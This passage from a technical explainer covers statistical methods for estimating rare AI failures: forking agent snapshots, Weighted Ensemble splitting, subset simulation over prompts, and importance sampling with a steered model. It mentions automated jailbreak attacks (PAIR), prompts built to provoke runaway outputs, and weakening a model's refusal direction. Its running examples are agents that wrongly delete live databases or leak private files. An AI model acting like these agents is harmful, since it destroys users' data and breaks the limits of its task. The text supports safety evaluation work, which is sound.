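The 40% is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 47%, but the 1 in 5,000 is based on a single case, so its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 1,100 in a million. Even if the 40% were exact, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 450 in a million, a roughly 220-fold range.

More forks do not narrow this range, because only more runs from the start can improve the estimate of how often the agent reaches the state. With 20,000 forks, we would know the conditional rate to within a percentage point, but the overall rate would still be uncertain by a factor of 220. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 100 near misses, or 500,000 runs.

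At the same confidence, the 5,000 runs without a failure put only an upper limit on the overall failure rate, about 7 in 10,000. The forks show that the failure can happen, and they add a lower limit of about 2 in a million. They do not reduce the upper limit, because the agent may also fail without passing through the state the forks start from.

The 40% also describes only one snapshot, and other runs may reach similar states from which failure is far more or far less likely.

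An earlier level can help with both problems. Suppose that 1 run in 50 gains access to the database, and 1 in 100 of those reaches the near miss. In 5,000 runs, about 100 gain access. If the tester forks each of them 50 times, about 50 of these 5,000 forks will reach the near miss, whereas another 5,000 ordinary runs would have produced one more near miss on average. The relative error of the estimated near-miss rate falls to about 17%, provided that all runs with access are equally likely to reach the near miss. The tester can then spread the last 200 forks over 50 different snapshots.

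### Choosing near misses after seeing the runs

In the calculation above, the tester recognised the near miss only after reading the transcripts, which can distort the estimate even if every fork is perfect.

The estimated overall rate depends on how widely the tester defines the state. Suppose that the agent opened an administrator session in 100 of the 5,000 runs, and that the near miss was one of these sessions. If the state is "the agent has opened an administrator session", the estimate is 100/5,000 × 40%, or 0.8%. If the state covers only the near miss, the estimate is 1/5,000 × 40%, or 0.008%. The same forks give estimates that differ by a factor of 100. The higher one would be right only if the other 99 sessions were equally dangerous, which the tester has not checked by forking them.

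A narrow description, however, makes a rare kind of near miss look more common than it is when it happens to turn up. Suppose there are 1,000 different ways to come close to deleting the database, and each occurs once in 5 million runs. Together they occur once in 5,000 runs, so the tester will probably see one or two. The tester will estimate the frequency of whichever kind turns up at 1 in 5,000, which is 1,000 times too high. If the developer then repairs that one weakness and subtracts 8 in 100,000 from the estimated risk, almost all of the actual risk will remain.

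Choosing which states to fork based on how the original run ended can also bias the estimate. Suppose that two kinds of near miss are equally common, and that continuations from one kind fail 90% of the time and from the other 10%. The failure rate given a near miss is then 50%. A tester who forks only the near misses that ended safely, perhaps because the others have already failed, will mostly fork the second kind and get about 18%. A tester who forks only the near misses that ended in failure will get about 82%.

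The point in a run where a tester forks matters in the same way. If the tester forks from the last step before a failure, nearly every fork will fail. But a state defined as "one step before the failure" can't be found in runs that did not fail, so nobody can count how often it occurs. The rule for choosing where to fork has to use only what has happened in the run so far. DIVERT's turning points do not satisfy this condition.

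*TraceGraph* (2026) describes a rule for coding agents. When a detector flags an agent as stuck, the system saves the workspace and the conversation, then runs three continuations from that state: one with no change, one with a higher sampling temperature, and one with a short note about the likely mistake. This gives a fair comparison of the three continuations for stuck agents. Calculating an overall success rate would also require knowing how often the detector fires and how often the other runs succeed.

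A tester can avoid these biases with a pilot, as when placing levels for splitting. The tester uses the pilot runs to write a rule for recognising near misses, then applies it to fresh runs. The tester forks all the fresh runs that meet the rule, or a random selection of them, at the point where each first meets it. The share of fresh runs that meet the rule, multiplied by the share of forks that fail, is an unbiased estimate of the rate of failures that pass through those states.

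### Failures that bypass the near miss

An agent can bypass a near miss just as it can skip a milestone. If N is the near miss, the overall rate is

P(failure) = P(N) × P(failure | N) + P(failure without N).

The estimate of 8 in 100,000 covers only the first term. None of the 4,999 runs that avoided the near miss failed, so the second term is below about 6 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That limit is more than seven times the estimate for the first term. A classifier that selects risky contexts in real conversations leaves the same gap, because failures may also occur in contexts it does not flag.

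Forking can't close this gap, because every fork starts inside N. The tester needs a state that every route to failure passes through. For example, an agent can't delete a database before it sends a command to a system that can delete it, so if the tester forks every run just before the first such command, the second term is zero. Many harmless runs will also reach that point, so the conditional failure rate will be far below 40%, and the tester will need more levels between that command and the deletion.

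## Splitting during text generation, and the choice of progress score

A tester can also fork a text while the model is still writing it, using a program that decides every few tokens which unfinished texts to copy. Liu and colleagues at Tulane University did this with Weighted Ensemble sampling, a form of splitting that Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim devised in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. The results depend heavily on the progress score.

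### Weighted Ensemble sampling

The method keeps a fixed number, N, of unfinished texts, each weighted by the share of the model's possible outputs it represents.

1. Start N copies of the prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every text by a few tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Compute a progress score for each text and sort the texts into bins, so that texts with similar prospects share a bin.
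4. In each bin, add up the weights to get W and decide how many texts, n, the bin will hold from now on. Draw n texts from the bin with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and give every drawn text the weight W/n.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the texts that the judge counts as failures.

Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of texts. Suppose there are eight texts with weight 1/8 each, six in a bin that looks harmless and two in a bin that looks likelier to fail. Each bin then gets four texts. Those in the harmless bin now weigh 3/16 each and those in the riskier bin 1/16 each, so the weights still add up to 1. If a text in the riskier bin later fails, it adds 1/16 to the estimate instead of 1/8.

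Fixed-effort splitting drops every run that does not reach the next level. Weighted Ensemble forks at fixed points in the text and always keeps some runs from the low-scoring bins. It can therefore still find a failure in a story that looks harmless until its last few words, although that story may carry a large weight.

### Why any bins give an unbiased estimate

The value function of an unfinished text is the probability that the model's continuation will end in failure. Let S be the sum over all N texts of each text's weight times its value function. At the start, every text is the bare prompt, so S equals the failure probability p. At the end, the value function is 1 for failures and 0 for the other texts, so S is the estimate. It remains to show that neither extending nor redrawing the texts changes S on average.

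When the model extends a text, the value function may rise or fall. Its average over all possible extensions, weighted by their probability, equals its value before the extension, because that earlier value already accounts for every extension the model might draw.

When the tester redraws a bin, a text with weight w has probability w/W of being chosen in each of the n draws, so it gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy weighs W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is still w.

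The bins and the numbers n cancel out, so a tester can sort the texts by any score, even a random one, and can change the score partway through or fit the bins to the texts at hand. These choices can depend only on what has happened so far. The argument also holds for an agent, with snapshots in place of unfinished texts, as long as the restored copies behave like the originals.

### How the bins affect the variance

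A poor score makes the estimate noisier. For a given set of texts, the redrawing step adds a variance of

Σ (W²/n) × v, summed over the bins,

where v is the weighted variance of the value function among the texts in a bin. If all the texts in a bin have the same value function, v is zero and it makes no difference which of them the tester copies.

Suppose that the two promising texts in the example each have a 10% chance of failing and the other six have no chance. S is then 2 × 1/8 × 0.1, or 2.5%. If the score puts the two promising texts in a bin of their own, redrawing adds no variance. If a useless score instead puts one promising text in each of two bins of four, each bin has a 32% chance of losing its promising text in the redraw. A single redrawing step then adds a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, about 60% of the true value.

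Extending the texts adds variance too. For large N, Liu and colleagues combine the two sources into

N × variance ≈ U + Σ (π²/α) × H, summed over all bins at all checkpoints.

Here π is the probability that a text from the original model falls into the bin, α is the share of the N texts that the bin receives, and H is the variance, within the bin, of the value function at the next checkpoint. U comes from the first extension, which no score can affect. The formula assumes that the tester fixes the bins in advance. Liu and colleagues fitted some of their bins to the texts, so they treat the formula as an approximation.

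The best allocation makes α proportional to π√H, but calculating it requires the value function. With equal numbers of texts per bin, doubling the number of bins reduces the variance only if the sum of π²H falls by more than half. Dividing a bin into parts with 90% and 10% of its probability raises its contribution to the variance by 64% if the two parts have the same prospects.

### Toxic stories

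The main experiment used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In one prompt, a girl finds a huge cabinet and tries to open it. The model wrote 20 more tokens, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the text. Of 1,048,576 stories sampled directly, 13 were toxic, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 texts and resampled them every four tokens. Sampling that many texts directly would produce 0.18 toxic stories on average.

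Liu and colleagues compared several progress scores. One was the classifier's harm score for the unfinished story. Another grouped stories by the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes. For this score, they averaged the last layer's numbers over the tokens written so far, sorted the stories into 12 clusters of similar averages, and switched to the harm score after eight tokens. They also tried random bins, as well as twisted sequential Monte Carlo and LMTailRisk, two forms of importance sampling that first train a proposal.

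The table gives the results per 100,000 stories. The gain is the number of directly sampled texts that would give the same variance, divided by the number used.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling of 14,336 texts (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Internal representations, then harm score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
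| Harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 (calculated) |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 (calculated) |

Liu and colleagues report 40 runs of each method, but the zero rates for Weighted Ensemble cannot come from 40 runs. They are consistent with 34 runs.

With random bins, redrawing only does harm. If all the texts in a bin have equal weight, a draw with replacement leaves out about 37% of them, and some of these would have become toxic. The gain of 0.18 is a very rough estimate, because only about three runs found any toxic story.

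The harm score has a different problem. On average, 97% of the stories were toxic at the end of a run, yet the estimates varied more than those from direct sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that a story of four or eight tokens rarely shows any toxicity, so stories with very different chances of becoming toxic get similarly low scores. The final toxic stories probably descended from a few early texts, whose weights varied greatly from run to run.

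The internal representations did better than direct sampling, but a single run still had a relative error of about 160%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 3.7 million texts, compared with 8.1 million for direct sampling. The reported effective sample size of 752 would imply an error under 4%, but that sample size is far too high because it treats the final toxic stories as independent, even though forks share ancestors.

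Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close the mean estimate is to the reference. The internal representations in the table are off by 4%, twisted sequential Monte Carlo by 10.5% and LMTailRisk by 35%. These differences could easily be chance, because the reference, with 13 toxic stories, has a relative error of 28%, and every mean in the table is within one standard error of it. On a prompt about a rhinoceros, the harm score alone came within 0.6% of the reference even though its gain was below 1. The spread between runs is better evidence, and it favours the internal representations.

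A tester might not get the same gain on a new problem. Liu and colleagues tried 16 kinds of internal representation with up to three rules for switching to the harm score, and the table shows one of the best variants for this prompt. A variant that used only the latest token's representation from the third layer had a gain of 1.01. No variant was best on all four prompts. The average over the last layer was the most consistent, and the variants they selected beat direct sampling on every prompt.

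The variance measured within a run is also an unreliable guide to the best score. Liu and colleagues estimated each checkpoint's contribution to the variance from the outcomes of the texts that descended from it. For random bins, the estimate was exactly zero at every checkpoint. This looks like the best possible result, but most of those runs had found no toxic stories, so there was no variation to measure.

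### Harmful replies

The second experiment estimated how often models with 7 and 8 billion parameters give harmful replies to requests from StrongREJECT, a set of prompts for testing safeguards. Each method had five runs of 1,024 replies, each 256 tokens long. The reference came from 10,000 direct samples. The table shows the relative errors of the mean for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is calculated by applying the gain formula to the reported spreads.

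| Category of request | Reference rate | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | LMTailRisk | Weighted Ensemble | Calculated gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 54% | 31% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 79% | 44% | 16% | 0.6 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 129% | 26% | 5.3 |

Weighted Ensemble had the smallest error in each category, but these events are hundreds or thousands of times more common than the toxic story. In the first two categories, directly sampling 1,024 replies would have been at least as precise. The gain of 5.3 for illegal goods fits the expectation that splitting helps more with rarer events, but five runs give such a rough estimate of the spread that the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 15.

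### Changing the definition of failure

Developers often revise their definition of failure after reading the results. Weighted Ensemble can reuse its finished texts under the new definition, because the original model generated all of them and their weights do not depend on the judge. A proposal trained to produce one kind of failure may almost never produce a kind that the developer adds later.

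Liu and colleagues tested this on the rhinoceros prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold after the runs, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Weighted Ensemble with internal representations estimated 28.5 from the existing texts. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated 11.3 and LMTailRisk 12.1, both less than half the reference.

The new estimate is unbiased if the developer doesn't tailor the new definition to the sampled texts. A definition written to fit one striking failure in those texts would make that failure look more common than it is.

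### The value function of an agent

For an agent, the value function (also called the committor) depends on the whole state, not only on the text the model has read. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) proves that using it as the progress score gives adaptive splitting the lowest possible variance when the number of runs is large. But computing it is usually much harder than estimating the rare probability.

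The same paper shows that, for large numbers of runs, adaptive splitting has at most twice the variance of naive Monte Carlo, even with the worst possible score. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) contrasts this with importance sampling, where a bad choice can increase the variance dramatically. The factor-of-two bound does not cover Weighted Ensemble, which redraws its texts differently.

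A progress score doesn't have to be an accurate probability to be useful. Levels depend only on how the score orders the states, so a score from 1 to 10 that always ranks the more dangerous state higher gives the same levels as the value function. Weighted Ensemble only needs bins whose trajectories have similar chances of ending in failure.

### Substitutes for the value function

The progress score can be the number of human-defined milestones a run has passed, as counted by a program. The program can check facts outside the model's context, such as whether the agent has write access to the live database. But the count doesn't distinguish between runs at the same milestone, and it stays low for runs that fail in ways that skip the milestones.

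When milestones serve as a progress score, failures that skip them need not bias the estimate. The tester gives every failed run the maximum score, so a run that skips milestones and then fails passes all the remaining levels at once. However, such failures make the estimate vary widely from one experiment to the next. For example, if the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and half of the failures skip the milestones, a tester who starts 10,000 runs will see a failure of this kind only about one time in twenty. The estimate will be about ten times the true rate when one appears and about half the true rate otherwise.

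*Judge ratings of partial runs.* Another model can read each unfinished run and rate how close it seems to failure. If it rates the harm visible so far, it has the same weakness as the harm score in the toxic stories. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may do nothing visibly harmful until it issues the delete command, and by then it is too late for forking to help. The tester can ask the judge to predict failure instead, but the judge may still rate an agent that discusses the dangers of deletion and asks for permission as closer to failure than one that has made an unnoticed mistake. Rating also takes one model call per run at each checkpoint.

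Scores based on the model's internal representations gave the best results on toxic stories, but computing them requires access that outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, clustering texts with a separate text-embedding model instead. Clustering groups texts that the model represents similarly, and these may share a topic more than a level of danger. In the tests on harmful replies, the method averaged the representations over at most the first 96 tokens, then switched to the harm score. Over the hundreds of thousands of tokens in an agent run, one dangerous decision could have almost no effect on the average. The representations also reflect only what the model has read, so they would not show that a backup has failed if the agent has not checked it.

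A tester can train a model on finished runs to predict failure from intermediate states. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) uses this approach for simulations outside AI. Splitting also produces training data. For any state in a Weighted Ensemble run, dividing the total final weight of its failed descendants by the state's own weight gives an unbiased estimate of the value function at that state. A tester can therefore run a first round with a crude score and use the results to train a better score for the next round.

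The predictor learns only from failures that have already occurred, so it may give a low score to an unfamiliar route. The next round then makes fewer copies of runs on that route and finds even fewer failures there, which may lower the route's score further. The estimates remain unbiased, but most of them will be too low. A tester can reduce the risk by always continuing some low-scoring runs and by comparing results from scores built in different ways.

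### Two kinds of run with the same score

The most serious failure of a progress score can leave no sign in the results. Suppose that a run reaches a level when the agent opens an administrator session, which happens in one run in ten. In 99% of these runs the agent knows that the database is live, and 1 in 10,000 goes on to destroy data. In the other 1%, the agent has read an outdated note that calls the database a test copy, and half of these runs destroy data. The score checks only for the session, so it is the same for both kinds. The overall failure rate is

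0.1 × (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 5.1 in 10,000.

Nearly all of the failure rate comes from the runs with the note, which make up 1% of the snapshots at this level. A tester who saves ten snapshots will therefore miss these runs with probability 0.99^10, or 90%. The forks will then fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the tester will estimate an overall rate of 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000, which is about 50 times too low.

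More forks would only make the wrong estimate look more precise, because the ten snapshots would agree closely.

In the remaining 10% of tests, usually one of the ten snapshots is dangerous. The estimated conditional rate is then about 5% and the estimated overall rate is 50 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to the true rate.

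The chance of missing the dangerous kind is 37% with 100 snapshots and 5% with 300. Even with unlimited forks, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 96,000 runs from the start, compared with 196,000 for naive Monte Carlo. Splitting at this level therefore saves only about half of the starting runs, and the forks require additional compute.

When ten snapshots look alike, a tester can still calculate how common an unseen kind might be. A kind that made up 26% of arrivals would be absent from ten snapshots 5% of the time. If every run of that kind failed, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.6%, which is 2,600 times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Ten snapshots therefore give only a very loose upper limit on the risk.

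As with rare near misses, an earlier level would help if many agents read the outdated note but only a few believed it. The tester could fork every run just after the agent reads the note. But the tester can place a level there only if they know that the note matters, and 90% of the time, none of the ten snapshots comes from a run in which the agent believed it.

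## Subset simulation over prompts and over outputs

Splitting forks unfinished runs, while *subset simulation* works on finished samples. It takes the samples that came closest to failure, changes each one slightly and evaluates it again. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published the method in 2001, and engineers have used it to analyze structures ever since. For a building, a sample might be a list of random numbers describing one earthquake, and its closeness to failure might be measured by how far the building sways.

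### How the method works

1. Draw N independent samples of the input, run the system on each and score the results.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the level.
3. Start a chain from each kept sample by changing it slightly at random and running the system again. If the new result is still beyond the level, the changed sample comes next in the chain. Otherwise the old sample counts once more.
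4. Extend the chains until there are N samples beyond the level, then return to step 2.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current samples are failures.

If p0 is the share kept each time, m the number of sample sets and n_F the number of failures in the last set, the estimate is

p ≈ p0^(m−1) × n_F/N.

Suppose N is 1,000, p0 is 0.1 and the fifth set contains 150 failures. The estimate is 0.1⁴ × 150/1,000, or 1.5 in 100,000. The first set takes 1,000 runs and each later set takes 900, because the 100 kept samples carry over, for a total of 4,600. The same number of independent runs would produce 0.07 failures on average. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 20%, which naive Monte Carlo would need 1.6 million runs to match. In practice the error is larger, because neighbouring samples in a chain resemble each other.

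Step 3 must also account for how common each input is. If the inputs are numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the method accepts a change from z to z′ with probability min(1, e^((z² − z′²)/2)), so it rejects some moves towards less likely values. Without this rule, the chains would drift into inputs that almost never occur, and the estimate would be wrong.

Subset simulation generates every new sample as a complete run from the start, so unlike splitting it needs no snapshots and no score for unfinished runs. It can also revise an early choice that all forks of a late snapshot would share. But it has to compute the whole run each time, and it needs a way to change the input that usually changes the result only a little.

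### Rare failures across prompts

When the prompt varies, each sample is a prompt and the estimate is the share of prompts that lead to failure. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an early study of this kind, estimates how often a model's most likely next token on random inputs is one particular token. It uses importance sampling, with proposals built by searching for inputs that produce that token. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) also estimate rare outcomes over a distribution of inputs, using school mathematics benchmarks on which models now make very few mistakes.

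RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applies subset simulation itself. Prompts have no obvious small change, so RareTrap generates each one from 200 normally distributed numbers, which can be shifted slightly. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the token embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, and the token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. A small shift in the numbers moves every point slightly, which changes some tokens but not necessarily all. The target model only has to accept and return text.

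The team tested two behaviours, over-generation (an answer of at least 20,000 tokens) and degenerate repetition (an answer in which nearly all short token sequences are repeats). Both have a natural graded score, so the levels can rise gradually. For example, an answer of 2,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 200. The table shows estimated over-generation rates for some of the ten open-weight models and the two commercial ones.

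| Model | Prompts built with the model's own tokens | Prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | not tested | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | not tested | 0.034% |

RareTrap starts with 200 prompts and stops there if at least 20 of them fail. That happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, so the paper's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" describes ordinary sampling of common failures. The other tests took 1,900 evaluations for failure rates between 1% and 10%, 2,800 for rates between 0.1% and 1%, and 3,700 for lower rates. At GPT-5.4's failure rate, 1,900 independent prompts would have produced about 25 failures, so subset simulation gained little.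 At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, 3,700 independent prompts would have produced about one.

All of these rates are higher than 1 in 100,000. In the four configurations that the team also sampled directly, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The team claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons.

Changing the surrogate changed the estimate for Nemotron-Nano 59-fold. The prompts are strings of tokens picked by their position in a model's token space. Few users would type such strings, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them before the model could answer. The team warns that its probabilities are reference measures for comparing models on the same prompts, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

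Tied scores can bias the estimate, as in adaptive splitting. When the team used 100 random numbers instead of 200 for Qwen3-14B, the first two levels were both 275 tokens, so about nine in ten of the samples that reached the first level must have had exactly that length. Every sample that reached the first level also reached the second, so the true conditional rate was 1, but the formula would have multiplied the estimate by 0.1. The team gives no estimate for that test and acknowledges that its method does not yet correct for ties.

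### Levels learned from hidden states

Most harmful behaviour has no easy score like answer length. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) take the score from a judge model's internal representations. Another model attacked the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with PAIR, a method that rewrites a harmful request turn by turn until the target complies. The judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, processed each response. The team compressed the judge's representations and found the direction along which the responses differed most. A response's score is its position along that direction.

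A high score does not always mean a successful attack, so the team corrects the estimate with labelled examples. Let A be the event that the score passes a threshold and T the event that the attack succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

P(T) = P(A) × P(T | A) / P(A | T).

If 1 response in 100,000 passes the threshold, 90% of the responses that pass are successful attacks, and 75% of all successful attacks pass, the estimated rate of successful attacks is 1.2 in 100,000.

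The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about ±28%. Close agreement is also easier to get than it looks, because if P(A) and the two conditional rates all came from the same labelled examples, the formula would return the success rate in those examples exactly. When the team moved to a different kind of attack and kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42%, and new labels brought it down to 2.9%. A tester would therefore need labelled failures of each new kind before trusting the result.

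The rarity in this experiment also comes from an assumption. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the team multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. Any error in that share carries over to the estimate.

SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, provided that the estimates at each level are not too high on average. This holds even if the tester stops at a level chosen during the run. For safety testing, a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability would be more useful, and SCARCE's guarantee does not provide one.

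### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the sample is the model's output, and a tester can change it by rewriting part of the text. Dorman and colleagues did this with transition path sampling, a technique from chemistry. They cut an output at a random token and let the model write a new ending. If the new output has a higher score, it replaces the old one. If its score is lower by d, it replaces the old one with probability e^(−λd), where λ sets how strongly the method favours high scores.

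Unlike subset simulation, this method has no hard levels. The team raised λ in ten steps and used a second set of chains to search for unusually low scores in the same way. They then weighted each output to undo the bias toward extreme scores, estimating the missing scale factors from the overlap between samples drawn at neighbouring values of λ.

The experiments used 100-token stories about a rhinoceros from the 8-million-parameter model. One score was a readability index, so the rare event was a children's story that is very hard to read. The other was the probability the model gave to its own output. With about 8 million generated outputs for each score, the method found outputs with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens produced 4.2 million stories and found almost nothing in that range. The hard-to-read stories were often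 highly repetitive, and in one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times.

The most extreme estimates are uncertain. When Dorman and colleagues recomputed their estimates from the first half of each chain, some in the far tail changed by an amount nearly as large as the estimates themselves. They conclude that the far-tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. No direct sample was large enough to check them, and Yang and colleagues describe this part of the results as unverified.

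Yang and colleagues then tested the method on events whose probabilities they had established separately. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They say that a method that changes one output a little at a time struggles to reach failures that look nothing like the outputs it already has. Their own method competes with this one, so a test by a third group would carry more weight. But their explanation fits Dorman and colleagues' own acknowledgement that the method needs a score that rises gradually. With a yes-or-no failure, every output before the first failure has the same score, so λ cannot favour one over another. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a substitute score, such as the number of words that hint at unsafe text.

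### What agents make harder

An engineer can make a simulated earthquake slightly stronger, but there is no equivalent small change to a task such as "clean up the customer database". Changing one word may make no difference or may produce another task entirely. RareTrap's way of changing prompts produces ones that few users would write. A tester could instead build tasks from separate settings, such as the number of customers, the age of the backup and the speed of the server, and redraw one setting at a time from its usual distribution. The estimate would then apply to the generated tasks, which may contain dangerous combinations more or less often than real users' tasks do.

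Rewriting the end of an agent's run is easier to define, but the tester forks the run at a random step, so the method needs a snapshot at every step and loses the main practical advantage of subset simulation. Agent runs vary in length, so the acceptance rule needs an extra factor, the old length divided by the new one. Without it, long runs would appear too often, in proportion to their length.

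Early decisions are especially hard to change this way. In a 100-token story, a random cut falls within the first ten tokens only about one time in ten. A story regenerated from such an early point rarely scores as high as the old one, so the method usually rejects it. If an agent decides in its second step that the live database is a test copy, nearly all the samples in its chain will contain the same mistake.

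RareTrap made the open-weight models always choose the most likely token, so each prompt had exactly one answer. The two commercial models it tested sampled their answers at random, and an agent's tasks also have no fixed outcome. Subset simulation still works in principle if the tester stores each run's result with its task and doesn't rerun the task to check. But the more an outcome depends on chance, the less likely it is to survive a small change to the task. Suppose chance alone decides whether a run passes a level that 1 run in 1,000 passes. Running 900 slightly changed tasks would then give about one new sample beyond the level. The other 899 places would go to copies of the 100 runs that started the chains, and within another level or two the estimate would rest on a handful of runs.

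Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that when a physical system can fail in several ways, the chains may stay in one region of the inputs and give an inaccurate estimate. Suppose that an agent leaks private files either by email or through a public link, and that nine in ten leaks use the link. If the score rises early in runs that lead to an email leak but only at the end in runs that lead to a link leak, the first level may keep only email runs. In that case, the final estimate will be about ten times too low, because small changes to an email run seldom turn it into a link run and the estimate will miss most link leaks.

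Kanjilal and Bect choose levels that keep samples in several directions of the input space, so their method needs inputs that have directions, such as lists of numbers. Dorman and colleagues, whose chains often got stuck in repetitive text, suggest running chains with strong and weak preferences side by side and letting them exchange samples. For short stories, the extra chains need little compute. For agents, even the original experiment would be hard to repeat, because the roughly 400 million tokens it used per score would be enough for fewer than 1,000 runs of the length that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

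## Importance sampling with a steered model

Splitting and subset simulation generate every sample with the original model. In importance sampling, the tester instead runs an altered model that fails often, then weights each run to correct for the alteration. One way to alter a model is activation steering, which changes the model's internal representations as it writes but leaves its parameters the same, so nobody has to train a new model.

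### The weight of an agent run

Suppose a run has K steps. At step k the model reads the context C_k and writes the output G_k, and the environment returns a reply. Let p(G_k | C_k) be the probability that the original model writes G_k, q(G_k | C_k) the probability that the proposal writes it, and e_k the probability that the environment replies as it did. The original model produces the whole run with probability

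P = p(G_1 | C_1) × e_1 × ... × p(G_K | C_K) × e_K.

The proposal's probability, Q, has q in place of p. The weight of the run is P/Q. If both models face the same environment, every e_k appears in P and in Q and cancels, which leaves

w = [p(G_1 | C_1) / q(G_1 | C_1)] × ... × [p(G_K | C_K) / q(G_K | C_K)].

The tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely a server was to time out or a customer to change their mind. The probability of drawing the task cancels in the same way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for conversations with a simulated user, but reports tests of importance sampling only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

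The estimate of the failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. It is unbiased because the proposal produces a given run with probability Q and that run has weight P/Q, so on average it contributes P, its probability under the original model.

Suppose an agent deletes a live database only if it skips a backup check and then issues the delete command. The original model skips the check 1 time in 1,000 and then issues the command 1 time in 100. The server accepts the command 70% of the time, so the failure rate is 7 in a million. A proposal that skips the check 1 time in 5 and then issues the command 1 time in 2 fails in 7% of its runs. If the two models assign the same probabilities to everything else, each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.2) × (0.01/0.5), or 1/10,000, and the estimate is still 7 in a million on average. The server's 70%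 acceptance rate is the same for both models, so it cancels out of the weight.

The tester needs the probability of every token the agent wrote, including any reasoning that users never see, under both the original and steered models and at the sampling settings used in deployment. Steering requires access to the model's internals, as do progress scores based on internal representations.

The proposal must be able to produce every failure that the original can. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so in theory this condition holds. But some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, and a proposal that uses one never produces failures that need those tokens. The estimate is then too low on average, however many runs the tester makes.

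The environment must also respond the same way to the same actions from either model. If the steered model generates tokens more slowly and hits more time limits, the e_k no longer cancel. Any other model in the run, such as a simulated user, must stay unsteered, or the weight must include its tokens too.

### Making a less safe version

To steer a model, a researcher records its internal representations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction that tracks a tendency, in this case refusing, and the researcher weakens or strengthens it while the model writes. Stronger steering makes failures more frequent, but it also makes the text less like the original model's, so the importance weights vary more.

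Angell and colleagues use two further settings to keep the proposal close to the original model. The first, mixing, averages the steered and original models' probabilities at each token. The second, switching, has the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. After the switch, every ratio p/q equals 1, so the rest of the reply doesn't change the weight, however long it is. Switching suits harmful requests because the opening words often determine whether a reply refuses or complies.

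Pilot samples determine the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The pilot draws replies at randomly chosen settings and gives each harmful reply its importance weight. The best settings are those that make the weighted harmful replies most likely. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event estimation.

We can only learn from failures that occur in the pilot. Yang and colleagues object that finding such examples may itself be a rare-event problem, and they change the model's parameters instead. The objection is weaker for building the steering direction than for tuning it, because examples for building it can be obtained by instructing the model. For traits such as flattery, Angell and colleagues told the model to show the trait and used those replies as examples. But an agent told to delete a database may do it quite differently from one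 that does it by mistake, and the direction would then favour the wrong kind of deletion.

### Tests on harmful replies

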